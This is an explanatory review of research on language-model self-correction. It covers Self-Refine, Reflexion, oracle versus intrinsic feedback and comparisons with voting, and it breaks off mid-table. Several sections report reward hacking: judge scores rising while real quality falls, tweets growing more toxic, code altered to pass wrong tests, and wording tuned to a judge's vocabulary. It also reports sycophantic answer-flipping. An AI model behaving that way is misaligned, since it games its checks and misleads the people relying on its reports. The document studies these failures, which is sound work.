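# Failures of self-correction and reward hacking when language models refine their own work

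## How a model revises its own work, and the two ways it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training sets the program's internal numbers, called weights. After training, a user steers the model only through its input, called a prompt. To have the model revise an answer, one prompt includes the answer and asks for criticism, and the next includes that criticism and asks for a better version. Researchers call this self-correction or self-refinement. It requires more computation, but no new training data or human reviewer.

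*The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes self-revision as a standard pattern at inference time, when a trained model answers requests, and as a building block of training methods in which a model learns from its own output. Both uses assume that a model's judgment of its work adds information that the first draft lacked. Experiments since 2023 give two reasons to doubt this. Models that reviewed their reasoning without outside help often failed to fix it, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Models that repeatedly revised their work to raise a score sometimes did so without improving the work, or while making it more harmful in ways the score didn't measure.

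### One loop, step by step

The best-known version of the procedure is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One of its tasks was to invent an acronym for a title, and the prompt that taught the model to revise included a worked example of a full cycle. The title is "Computer Science Conference and Education" and the first output is CSCE. The judging step rates CSCE out of 5 for ease of pronunciation (4), ease of spelling (5), relation to the title (5), positive connotation (5) and how well known it is (2), with a sentence of reasoning for each. It gives the total as 20 out of 25, although the scores add up to 21. The revising step takes the title, acronym, comments and scores and returns CSCLE. The judging step rates CSCLE at 23, and the next round would start from there.

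The entire three-point gain comes from the "well-known" score, which rises from 2 to 5 next to a comment that CSCLE is "not a well-known acronym". The scores for pronunciation, spelling, relation and connotation do not change. The title has also changed, to "Computer Science Conference and Learning Experience", which fits the new letters. CSCLE does not seem to be the better acronym. The researchers say they wrote the scores and the improved version for such examples themselves.

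Given a task x, a generator G produces a first output, y₀ = G(x). A judge J returns feedback on the output of round t, fₜ = J(x, yₜ), which may include a numerical proxy score, S(x, yₜ). The generator then produces the next version from the task and all outputs and feedback so far: yₜ₊₁ = G(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ). In Self-Refine, one model serves as both G and J, with different prompts. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, up to four in most of the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

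S is a proxy for the true quality Q(x, y), which is how good the output is by the standard the user had in mind. Researchers can't measure Q directly, so they approximate it with human ratings, known answers or tests that the loop never uses. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, advises them to state what such a check measures rather than treat it as the truth.

Scores do not always rise from one revision to the next. In one run that Madaan and colleagues report, four successive acronyms (USTACCSF, TACC-SIM, TACCSF, TACC-SIMF) scored 11, 17, 12 and 17. Because of such swings, the procedure for this task keeps the version with the highest score instead of the last one. S therefore guides the revisions and also determines which version is kept, so a mistake in S can distort both steps.

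### Self-Refine, Reflexion and the source of the feedback

The first results looked very good. Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt. On dialogue, an automatic judge preferred GPT-4's refined replies 74.6% of the time and its first replies 25.4%. Some of these figures rest on a language model's preferences, but people saw gains too. In a blind comparison of acronyms, which the researchers judged themselves, the refined version won 45% of the time and the first version 12%, with the rest tied.

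Mathematics was the exception: on grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% and GPT-4 moved from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains grew to 4.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.9 for GPT-4 when the known answer decided whether a revision went ahead. However, an appendix describes the maths loop in general as using the correct label to decide when to move on, so it is unclear whether even the smaller gains came from the model alone.

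Much of the later dispute is about exactly this point, where the feedback comes from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, gave the strictest case its name. In intrinsic self-correction the model reviews and revises its answer with no information from outside itself. External feedback brings such information in, from a person, another model, a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs the code. Oracle feedback is external feedback that uses the known correct answer, typically to stop the loop as soon as the model gets there. A user who already had the answer would have little reason to ask the model, and Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, accordingly class oracle set-ups as unrealistic. (They use the word more broadly, and count human feedback and stronger models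 as oracles too.)

Kamoi and colleagues add that a study of whether revision helps should start from the best answer the model can give with the information at hand. If only the reviewing step has access to a search engine, an improvement may just show that search engines are useful. The same problem arises if only the reviewing step has clear instructions. Huang and colleagues point out that in one Self-Refine task, which asked for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the first prompt did not clearly require all of them and the feedback prompt did.

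*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the other founding paper of that year, mixed several kinds of feedback in a loop for agents, which are models that take many steps in some environment. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt begins with up to three of these notes. With this method, GPT-4 solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, compared with 80% in a single attempt. In a text game of household chores, an agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, with a hand-written rule to flag attempts in which the agent repeated itself or took too long.

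In all of these runs, the model had outside help in correcting itself. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a comparison with the right answer determined whether the agent tried again, which is oracle feedback. For programming, the model wrote up to six small tests and a computer ran them. This is external feedback, but it was only as reliable as the tests the model wrote. On MBPP, a second set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion did slightly worse on MBPP than a single attempt (77.1% against 80.1%).

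Shinn and colleagues also ran their method without tests. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, a single attempt solved 60%, the full method 68%, and reflection without tests 52%. They attribute the drop to the model being unable to tell whether its current program was correct, so it went on editing programs that already worked. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, which is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the flat maths results in Self-Refine.

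### When the judge cannot tell right from wrong

A refinement loop fails in the first way when the judge's verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. If a share a of first answers is correct, and a round of revision corrects each wrong answer with probability w and spoils each right one with probability r, accuracy changes by (1 − a)w − ar. When 90% of first answers are correct, a review that repairs three in ten of the errors still lowers accuracy if it spoils more than one in thirty of the correct answers. For a given w, the more accurate the first answers are, the smaller the share of them that revision can spoil before accuracy falls. With oracle feedback, the loop stops at a right answer, so r is zero and accuracy cannot fall, however poor the model's judgement is.

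Huang and colleagues, who found that accuracy tended to drop without the oracle, give an example in which GPT-3.5 must work out how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5.00. The model first answers $75, which is correct. It is then prompted to review its answer and find problems with it. In the review, it again calculates $2.50 a day, but multiplies by 15 instead of 30 because a pack lasts two days, and changes its answer to $37.50. The review prompt gave the model no new facts, only a request to find problems, and the model responded by creating one.

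When refinement fails, the cause seems to be the model's feedback more than its rewriting. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed refinements of code and maths. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6% was the feedback good but the revision faulty. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to vary with the task, since a model may recognise an inappropriate reply quite well and still miss an error in its own reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* points out that measured accuracy can also change after a revision merely because the grading software could extract an answer from the second output but not from the first.

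### When the score comes apart from the work

In the second failure, each round of revision produces outputs that the judge rates higher, but the ratings no longer reflect what the user wanted. CSCLE is a small example of this. Researchers call the failure in-context reward hacking, after "reward hacking", the older term for when a system learns to exploit flaws in the reward it trains on. The newer term has two definitions.

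In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had models edit and score application essays. The model judge and the human raters used the same rubric. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when the judge's score, S, rises over the rounds while the human score, its measure of Q, stagnates or falls.

The other definition, from a separate group working at the same time whose lead author is also called Pan, concerns side effects. In the example this group cites, a loop revises tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets become more toxic. S may still be accurate, since the tweets may really be more engaging. The damage is measured by a second quantity, H (for harm), that S does not include.

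The definitions call for different remedies. A more accurate judge would close the gap between S and Q in the essay case, but a perfect measure of engagement would do nothing about toxicity, which somebody has to think of and add to the objective. Later work on code mostly fits the first definition. *COBALT* (2026) applies the term to models that change correct programs to satisfy incorrect tests, and finds that even recent models do so. *SpecBench* (2026) counts a related outcome when code is optimised repeatedly, in which a program runs faster on the public measurement but no faster on a private one.

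An inaccurate score does not always lead to hacking. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a judge that adds the same constant to every rating. Its ratings are too high, but it still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting the outputs it rates highest does no harm. Hacking depends on whether S ranks some bad outputs above good ones and whether the loop can reach those bad outputs. For the same reason, the raw difference S − Q is not very informative unless both use a common scale. A clearer sign of hacking is that S rises while Q falls after a revision, so that S(x, yₜ₊₁) > S(x, yₜ) and Q(x, yₜ₊₁) < Q(x, yₜ).

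### Changing behaviour without changing weights

We can describe a revision loop as optimisation even though the model's weights don't change, because the model's output depends on both its weights and its input, and the loop changes the input. After three rounds, the input contains the original task x plus three drafts, three sets of comments and three scores, which make some continuations more likely than they were with x alone.

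Drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score shifts the results towards whatever the scorer rewards, including flaws. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this as a reward hacking risk at deployment. Wahi cites a limit on the shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The selected answers lie at most ln n − (n − 1)/n from the model's ordinary ones, or about 0.64 for four samples. That limit assumes independent draws, but in a refinement loop each draft depends on the feedback to earlier drafts. There is no comparably simple bound for the effect of text in a prompt, where one added line can change the output a great deal.

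*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes how the two failures combine. If the scorer has a flaw, a method that keeps only high-scoring outputs in the context will tend to keep outputs that exploit the flaw, and these then serve as examples for the next attempt. Wahi reports a production case in which changing a prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the rate at which the judge accepted the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at that did not change. This is one incident, not a controlled experiment, but it shows how much wording alone can affect a judge's acceptance rate.

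A refinement loop's influence ends when its context is gone, unless someone reuses a prompt that the loop revised. Self-judging training has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, using the model's own verdicts as rewards or to decide which outputs enter the next round of training data. Wahi notes that such updates can make behaviour that was extremely unlikely readily available on many inputs. A consistent bias in the verdicts used for training can affect every later answer of that type, whereas a bad verdict in a loop spoils only one answer. When the same model is both generator and judge, each update to the generator also changes the judge, so the standard can drift along with the outputs it is supposed to check.

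Training a model to correct itself differs from training it on its own judgements. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) mentions two methods for training self-correction. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to teach correction over several turns. S²R trains a model to verify and correct its work, using signals on both final results and the steps towards them. If those signals come from checking against known answers, the feedback is external, and success shows that a model can learn to correct itself. It remains open whether the model could have learned this from its own judgements alone.

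## Reasoning tests with and without the correct answer as a guide

By late 2023, several papers had reported that language models could review and correct their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested this on benchmarks where earlier studies had found large gains, once with the correct answer as a guide and once without it. The models they used are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still respond to the paper or use its controls.

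### The same loop with the oracle removed

The model answered a question, was prompted to review its answer, and was then prompted to answer the question again in light of the review. One round of review and revision took three calls to the model, including the initial answer, and two rounds took five.

The first of the three tests, GSM8K, has 1,319 grade-school maths word problems. The second, CommonSenseQA, has 1,221 everyday multiple-choice questions with five options each. The third was the set of 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used for Reflexion. The models had to answer these from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question in all three tests. To save money, the researchers used random samples of 200 questions from each of the two larger tests for GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

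The table gives accuracy in per cent, with oracle feedback and without it.

| Model and test | First answer | Oracle decides when to stop | One round, no oracle | Two rounds, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
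| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

All six scores rose with the oracle, but without it all six were lower after two rounds than at the start. Some of these drops are small. GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 91.5 on GSM8K, a difference of eight questions out of 200, and GPT-3.5 lost about one point on the same test. But GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be noise, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 on GSM8K over two rounds.

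On CommonSenseQA, random guessing with the oracle would improve accuracy almost as much as GPT-3.5's self-correction with the oracle did. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Someone who knows which answers are wrong and gets up to two random guesses among the four remaining options will find the right answer half of the time. This would add 12.1 percentage points to accuracy, compared with the 13.9 points GPT-3.5 gained.

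Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time after two rounds on GSM8K. When it did switch, it changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. It switched more on CommonSenseQA, which the researchers attributed to wrong options that sound relevant to the question. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct, so the main obstacle is likely detecting errors.

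The result also held for other kinds of problems. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of self-correction to the same version of GPT-3.5 on five tasks, including addition in base 9 and puzzles about family relationships. Accuracy fell on all five, even with clean worked examples in the prompt. On base 9 addition, it fell from 46.4% to 24.3%.

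Another control used the Self-Refine task of writing text that includes given concepts, where the first prompt had been less clear than the feedback prompt. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised concept coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts with a later version of GPT-3.5 and saw a rise from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to use all of the concepts, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%. The earlier gain therefore came from instructions that could have been in the first prompt.

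### How good a revision has to be

The formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − a)w − ar, helps to explain why strong models lost ground here. It gives a break-even rule for a model with a share a of right first answers. Revision helps only if the chance of repairing a wrong answer, w, is large enough compared with the chance of spoiling a right one, r:

w / r > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that a first answer is correct. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, a was 0.955, so w had to be more than about 21 times r. GPT-4 first answered 191 of the 200 sampled questions correctly and nine incorrectly. Even if it had repaired all nine, its accuracy would have fallen if it had spoiled more than nine (4.7%) of the 191 correct answers.

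The rule can also be written as a < w/(w + r). A reviewer that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones improves any model whose accuracy is below 75% and harms any model above it. If those rates stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would move towards 75% from either side. In practice, w and r change with the model, the questions and the prompt, so rates measured on one test can't be applied to another.

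It also follows that a reviewer with some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can still lower accuracy. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) found this in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment, where a simulated user challenges the model's answer. They tested ten models on seven classification tasks with five different challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17%. All ten changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell 6.4 points because it had many more right answers to change.

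Some of these challenges gave the model a false hint about the answer, so the experiment is not a pure test of intrinsic self-correction. On average, "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered scores by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. Laban and colleagues interpret the changes as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with what a user seems to believe.

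### Does the wording of the prompt explain the losses?

If a doubtful user can make a model abandon a right answer, perhaps a doubtful review prompt can too. One of Huang and colleagues' prompts was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", followed by a request to improve the answer based on those problems. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, object that this wording suggests there is a mistake. In their example, GPT-3.5 is asked where one can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chooses "field". When asked to find problems, it notes that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When a more neutral prompt asks it to verify that its answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

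They compared three sets of prompts on six tests, with four models. The first set was the one Huang and colleagues had used, the second told the model to check if the answer was correct, and the third avoided words like "correct" and "incorrect". They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text, to zero, so that the model took the most likely one. At this setting, all four models improved on average with the third set, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

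On CommonSenseQA, with the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 changed 149 of its 927 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 32 of its 294 wrong answers. With the neutral prompt, it changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12 wrong answers, a net gain of one question out of 1,221. The neutral wording prevented nearly all of the damage by making the model rarely change its answers.

Temperature seems to matter less than wording. On the same test, GPT-3.5 with the neutral prompt gained 0.1 points at temperature zero and lost 1.9 at temperature one. With the "find problems" prompt, it lost 7.6 points even at temperature zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of temperature to the order in which a model writes its review. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons, so a little randomness could flip the verdict before any reasoning had taken place. Temperature hardly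 affected GPT-4-Turbo, which tended to reason first.

Temperature cannot account for the original result, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero and both lost accuracy. They also tried milder prompts. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question in 200. Liu and colleagues used the same version of the model with their neutral prompt, and its accuracy went from 94.5% to 95.0%, a gain of one question in 200. These results are about the same, despite the opposite titles of the two papers. Llama-2, however, still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds with the milder prompt.

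Liu and colleagues do report some larger gains. GPT-3.5 rose from 31 to 47 right answers on 100 HotpotQA questions, and Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. The Qwen result needs some caution, because the much smaller 3B model of the same family got 85.2% on its first attempt. The 14B model's low first score was probably due to something other than the maths, such as the format of its answers, and the second attempt may only have fixed that.

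### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

The strongest evidence for intrinsic self-correction comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model on 200 to about 500 items per benchmark. Revision produced a statistically significant gain on every benchmark when results were pooled over the five models. Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark.

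The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. In a SAT problem, the model gets a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x15 is false", and has to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy every condition. One of the problems had 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going down the list, so SAT has what the theory calls a wide generation-verification gap.

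Mistral Large solved 81 of the 234 SAT problems (34.6%) on its first attempt. Revision corrected 76 of its wrong answers (32.5% of all problems) and spoiled five of its right ones (2.1%), which raised its score to 65.0%. By the break-even rule, it needed to correct only 3.3% of its wrong answers to make up for the five it spoiled, and it corrected about half.

The table compares this case with some others. The rates come from the published counts and percentages. The fifth column shows what share of its wrong answers the model had to correct to offset the right answers it made wrong.

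| Model and test | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled (r) | Wrong answers repaired (w) | w needed to break even | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA, "find problems" | 75.9% | 16.1% | 10.9% | 50.7% | −9.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA, neutral prompt | 75.9% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 3.7% | +0.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6.2% | 49.7% | 3.3% | +30.3 | Stav and colleagues |
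| Gemini Pro, BBEH, open answers | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9.4% | 2.1% | +1.4 | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 37.9% | 19.6% | 20.4% | −0.5 | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 77.3% | 12.4% | 9.6% | +2.5 | Stav and colleagues |

BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions, of which only the multiple-choice ones are used here. The last row is unusual because accuracy rose even though Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 17 of its 22 right answers in revision. It had answered 200 questions, and it corrected 22 of the 178 it had got wrong. It would be strange to call this self-correction, since a model that starts this low has little to lose and almost any reshuffling of its answers might help. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this point: on questions with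 k options, switching a fraction of the answers at random lowers accuracy if the model was scoring above 1/k. The same algebra implies that switching raises accuracy if the model was scoring below 1/k.

On SAT, none of the five models changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of all problems when revising, compared with as many as 13.25% on BBEH and HLE.

To find out whether ease of checking explains the gains more generally, Stav and colleagues had two strong language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate the 23 kinds of puzzle in BBEH on how easily an answer can be verified and how much reasoning the puzzle requires. The average gain from revision correlated with ease of verification (a rank correlation of 0.65) and with the amount of reasoning (0.54), but hardly at all with baseline accuracy. A movie recommendation task, where answers are hard to verify and take little reasoning,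 ranked last, with an average loss of 4.3 points.

Ease of checking predicts the gains less consistently than the correlations suggest. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who lives in which house), which the judges rated as harder to check than most tasks. Matching brackets, which they rated easiest to check, gained only 3.1 points. For two of the five models, Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation with ease of checking was not significant. The ratings are also a language model's opinion of what is easy to check, which may differ from what is easy for the model being tested.

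Revision also hurt performance in Codenames, one of the word games, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the board and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7% of the time, even though its instructions were to accept a good clue unchanged. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Stav and colleagues say they checked that the revision prompts contained no new information about the task, but the prompts do differ in how they request an answer. On the open-ended BBEH puzzles, the first prompt describes the model as "a precise short-answer engine" and requests the exact string or number, while the revision prompt allows it to think step by step. On SAT, only the second prompt instructs the model to go through the conditions one by one. Some of the gain may therefore come from work that the model could have done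 in the first step, so the study may not pass the first-prompt control.

HLE is a cleaner comparison because its first prompt already asks for detailed step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved, by 1.2 to 7 points, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. These results are weaker evidence than the SAT results, but they still count against a general claim that revision without outside feedback lowers accuracy.

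### Revision against voting at the same cost

Huang and colleagues argued that revision should be compared with another method that uses the same amount of computation. They proposed self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. They tested this on debate, where several copies of a model read each other's answers and then revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 76.7%. Debate between three copies over two rounds, which takes nine responses per question, raised this to 83.0%, but a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

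Stav and colleagues did not make this comparison and left it for future work. The objection about compute still applies to their gains, although it is hard to apply to SAT. One formula can have several satisfying assignments, so votes may split among equally good answers. The SAT loop also uses only two calls, and voting between two samples is no better on average than taking one, because the samples either agree or tie. A fairer comparison would be with a model that draws several assignments and checks each one, which they also did not test.

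Mirzaei (2026) has since made the comparison for mathematics in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. The paper tested Self-Refine, Reflexion, debate and several other methods on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For every question, Mirzaei counted all the tokens (pieces of text) that a method generated, including the critiques. He then drew 16 independent answers per question, calculated how accurate a vote among any smaller number of them would be, and compared each method with the vote that used the same number of tokens.

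In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and ten were reliably worse, all of them methods in which the model inspects its own output. Only two of those ten results remain reliable under the strictest correction for the number of comparisons, so the individual results are less certain than the overall direction. Self-inspection scored below voting in all 18 comparisons that involved it. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retries still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

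This is consistent with the gains that Liu and colleagues found with the same family of models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.6% on GSM8K with a single answer and 88.9% after revision. Revision can improve on a single attempt and still do worse than several attempts that use the same number of tokens.

To test the judging step separately, Mirzaei had the model generate eight answers and choose the best, then compared its choice with the most common of the eight. With the smallest model, the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on one test and 11.3 on the other. With the 7B model, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Larger models may therefore be better at choosing among their answers, and a much stronger model might choose better than a vote does, but Mirzaei did not test any frontier models. Results from rewriting did not improve comparably with model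 size in the range he tested.

In its original form, Reflexion retries only when the model rates its own answer as incorrect. The 1.5B model rated all of its answers as correct, so Reflexion scored well for the compute it used because it made only one attempt at each question.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, offer an explanation of why voting is hard to beat when tokens are scarce. Suppose a model has a window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes, of which the question takes up q and fixed instructions take up c. An independent attempt then leaves W − q − c tokens for reasoning. A revision leaves only W − q − m − c, because the model also has to read the previous draft, which takes m tokens. They find that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the space for reasoning grows. It stays close to zero when there isn't enough space for a solution, then rises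 steeply and levels off. Using m tokens for a draft barely lowers accuracy where the curve is flat at the top, but can lower it sharply where the curve is steep.

Voting has a second advantage. Let δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two attempts. Then n attempts are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

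independent ones, and the accuracy of the vote rises with δ√n_eff. If ρ is 0.2, for example, nine attempts count as about three and a half. A single line of revision has n = 1, so it gets no such boost and has to make up for it by increasing δ, that is, by actually producing better answers. Votes amplify whatever the model leans towards, though. When the most likely answer is wrong, δ is negative and more votes make things worse, and this is where a good revision would have the most to offer.

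In experiments with five open models on four reasoning tasks, self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 settings where both methods had the same window and number of agents. Debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the window was large. These tests concern debate more than self-refinement. The theory shows how much a revision must improve an answer to be worth the space it takes, but not that revision fails to improve answers.

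At least one paper reports a contrary result. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a method that revises an answer and uses a measure of confidence to decide when to stop. On most of its benchmarks, the method matched or beat a vote over 20 samples while using between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 90.0% to the vote's 90.6%, with about a fifth of the tokens. On a harder competition set, with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it scored 11.7 points higher than the vote with nearly the same number of tokens.

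The loop in *CoRefine* differs from Self-Refine at the same step where the oracle helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A confidence signal that is right often enough could partly replace the oracle without access to the correct answer. That would lower r, and under the break-even rule, a small reduction in r helps an already accurate model more than a large improvement in w.

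## Tests that separate finding an error from fixing it

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after a revision shows whether the revision helped, but not what went wrong if it didn't. The model may not notice that its answer is wrong, may look for the error in the wrong place, or may find the error and replace it with another. To tell these apart, researchers use solutions with known errors. They can ask a model whether a solution is wrong (detection) and which step is wrong (location), or they can tell it which step is wrong and check whether it then reaches the right answer (repair).

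### Repair when the model knows where the error is

For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the five, at least three people checked each solution and marked the first wrong step, and they nearly always agreed. In one solution, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It dropped "hypochlorite" in the fourth step, which counts as an error even though the word reappears in the correct final answer.

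Five models then had to name the first wrong step or reply that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time, on puzzles that people could check without special expertise. When the models reasoned about each step separately, they rejected more of the error-free solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happened because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. For example, if a model has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independently of the others, it will reject about 46% of correct 12-step solutions (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46).

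To test repair, they used the labels to locate the first wrong step. They had PaLM 2 discard that step and everything after it, rewrite the step until it differed from the original (with at most eight tries), and continue to a new answer. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a random step. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
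|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

On four of the puzzles, giving the model the true location of its error led to about twice as many repairs as giving it a random one, and on matching brackets to more than three times as many. But 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, and a good part of the gain also appeared when the model restarted from a random step, which only gave it another attempt. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates how well models repair errors.

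The error's location is also oracle feedback, because it shows whether the solution contains an error. The procedure still turned some right answers into wrong ones, since a solution can contain an error yet reach the right answer. On the shuffled-objects task, the break-even rule implies that the procedure helps only if the model's accuracy is below about 87%. That limit is uncertain because the 6.7% of right answers made wrong is only three out of 45.

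In ordinary use nobody knows where the error is, so the researchers also simulated a locator that is sometimes wrong. On most of the puzzles, the gains from correcting wrong answers outweighed the losses from changing right ones once the locator was about 60% to 70% accurate. Neither GPT-4 nor a small PaLM 2 model, trained on four of the puzzles and tested on the fifth, reached that accuracy. The small model located errors better than the large PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

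Later results are mixed. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble locating the error in a student's solution even when given the reference solution. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the error had been located. This is less favourable to repair than Tyen and colleagues' title suggests, although the paper still considers monitoring the main bottleneck. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a method in which the model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, identifies the wrong one and resumes from the last correct one. Accuracy rose by 20% to 40% with an oracle to verify answers, and there was still a net gain without one.

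### The same error in the user's message and in the model's reply

GPT-4 was looking for errors in PaLM 2's solutions, and a model may treat its own text differently. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and has the model continue. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the user but finishes its own reply without correcting the error.

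Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message).

On questions as simple as this one, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 79.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 13.6% when it was in the model's own reply, a blind spot of 83%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across three sets of problems and 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. The table shows the average percentage of right answers, including for a version in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

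| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
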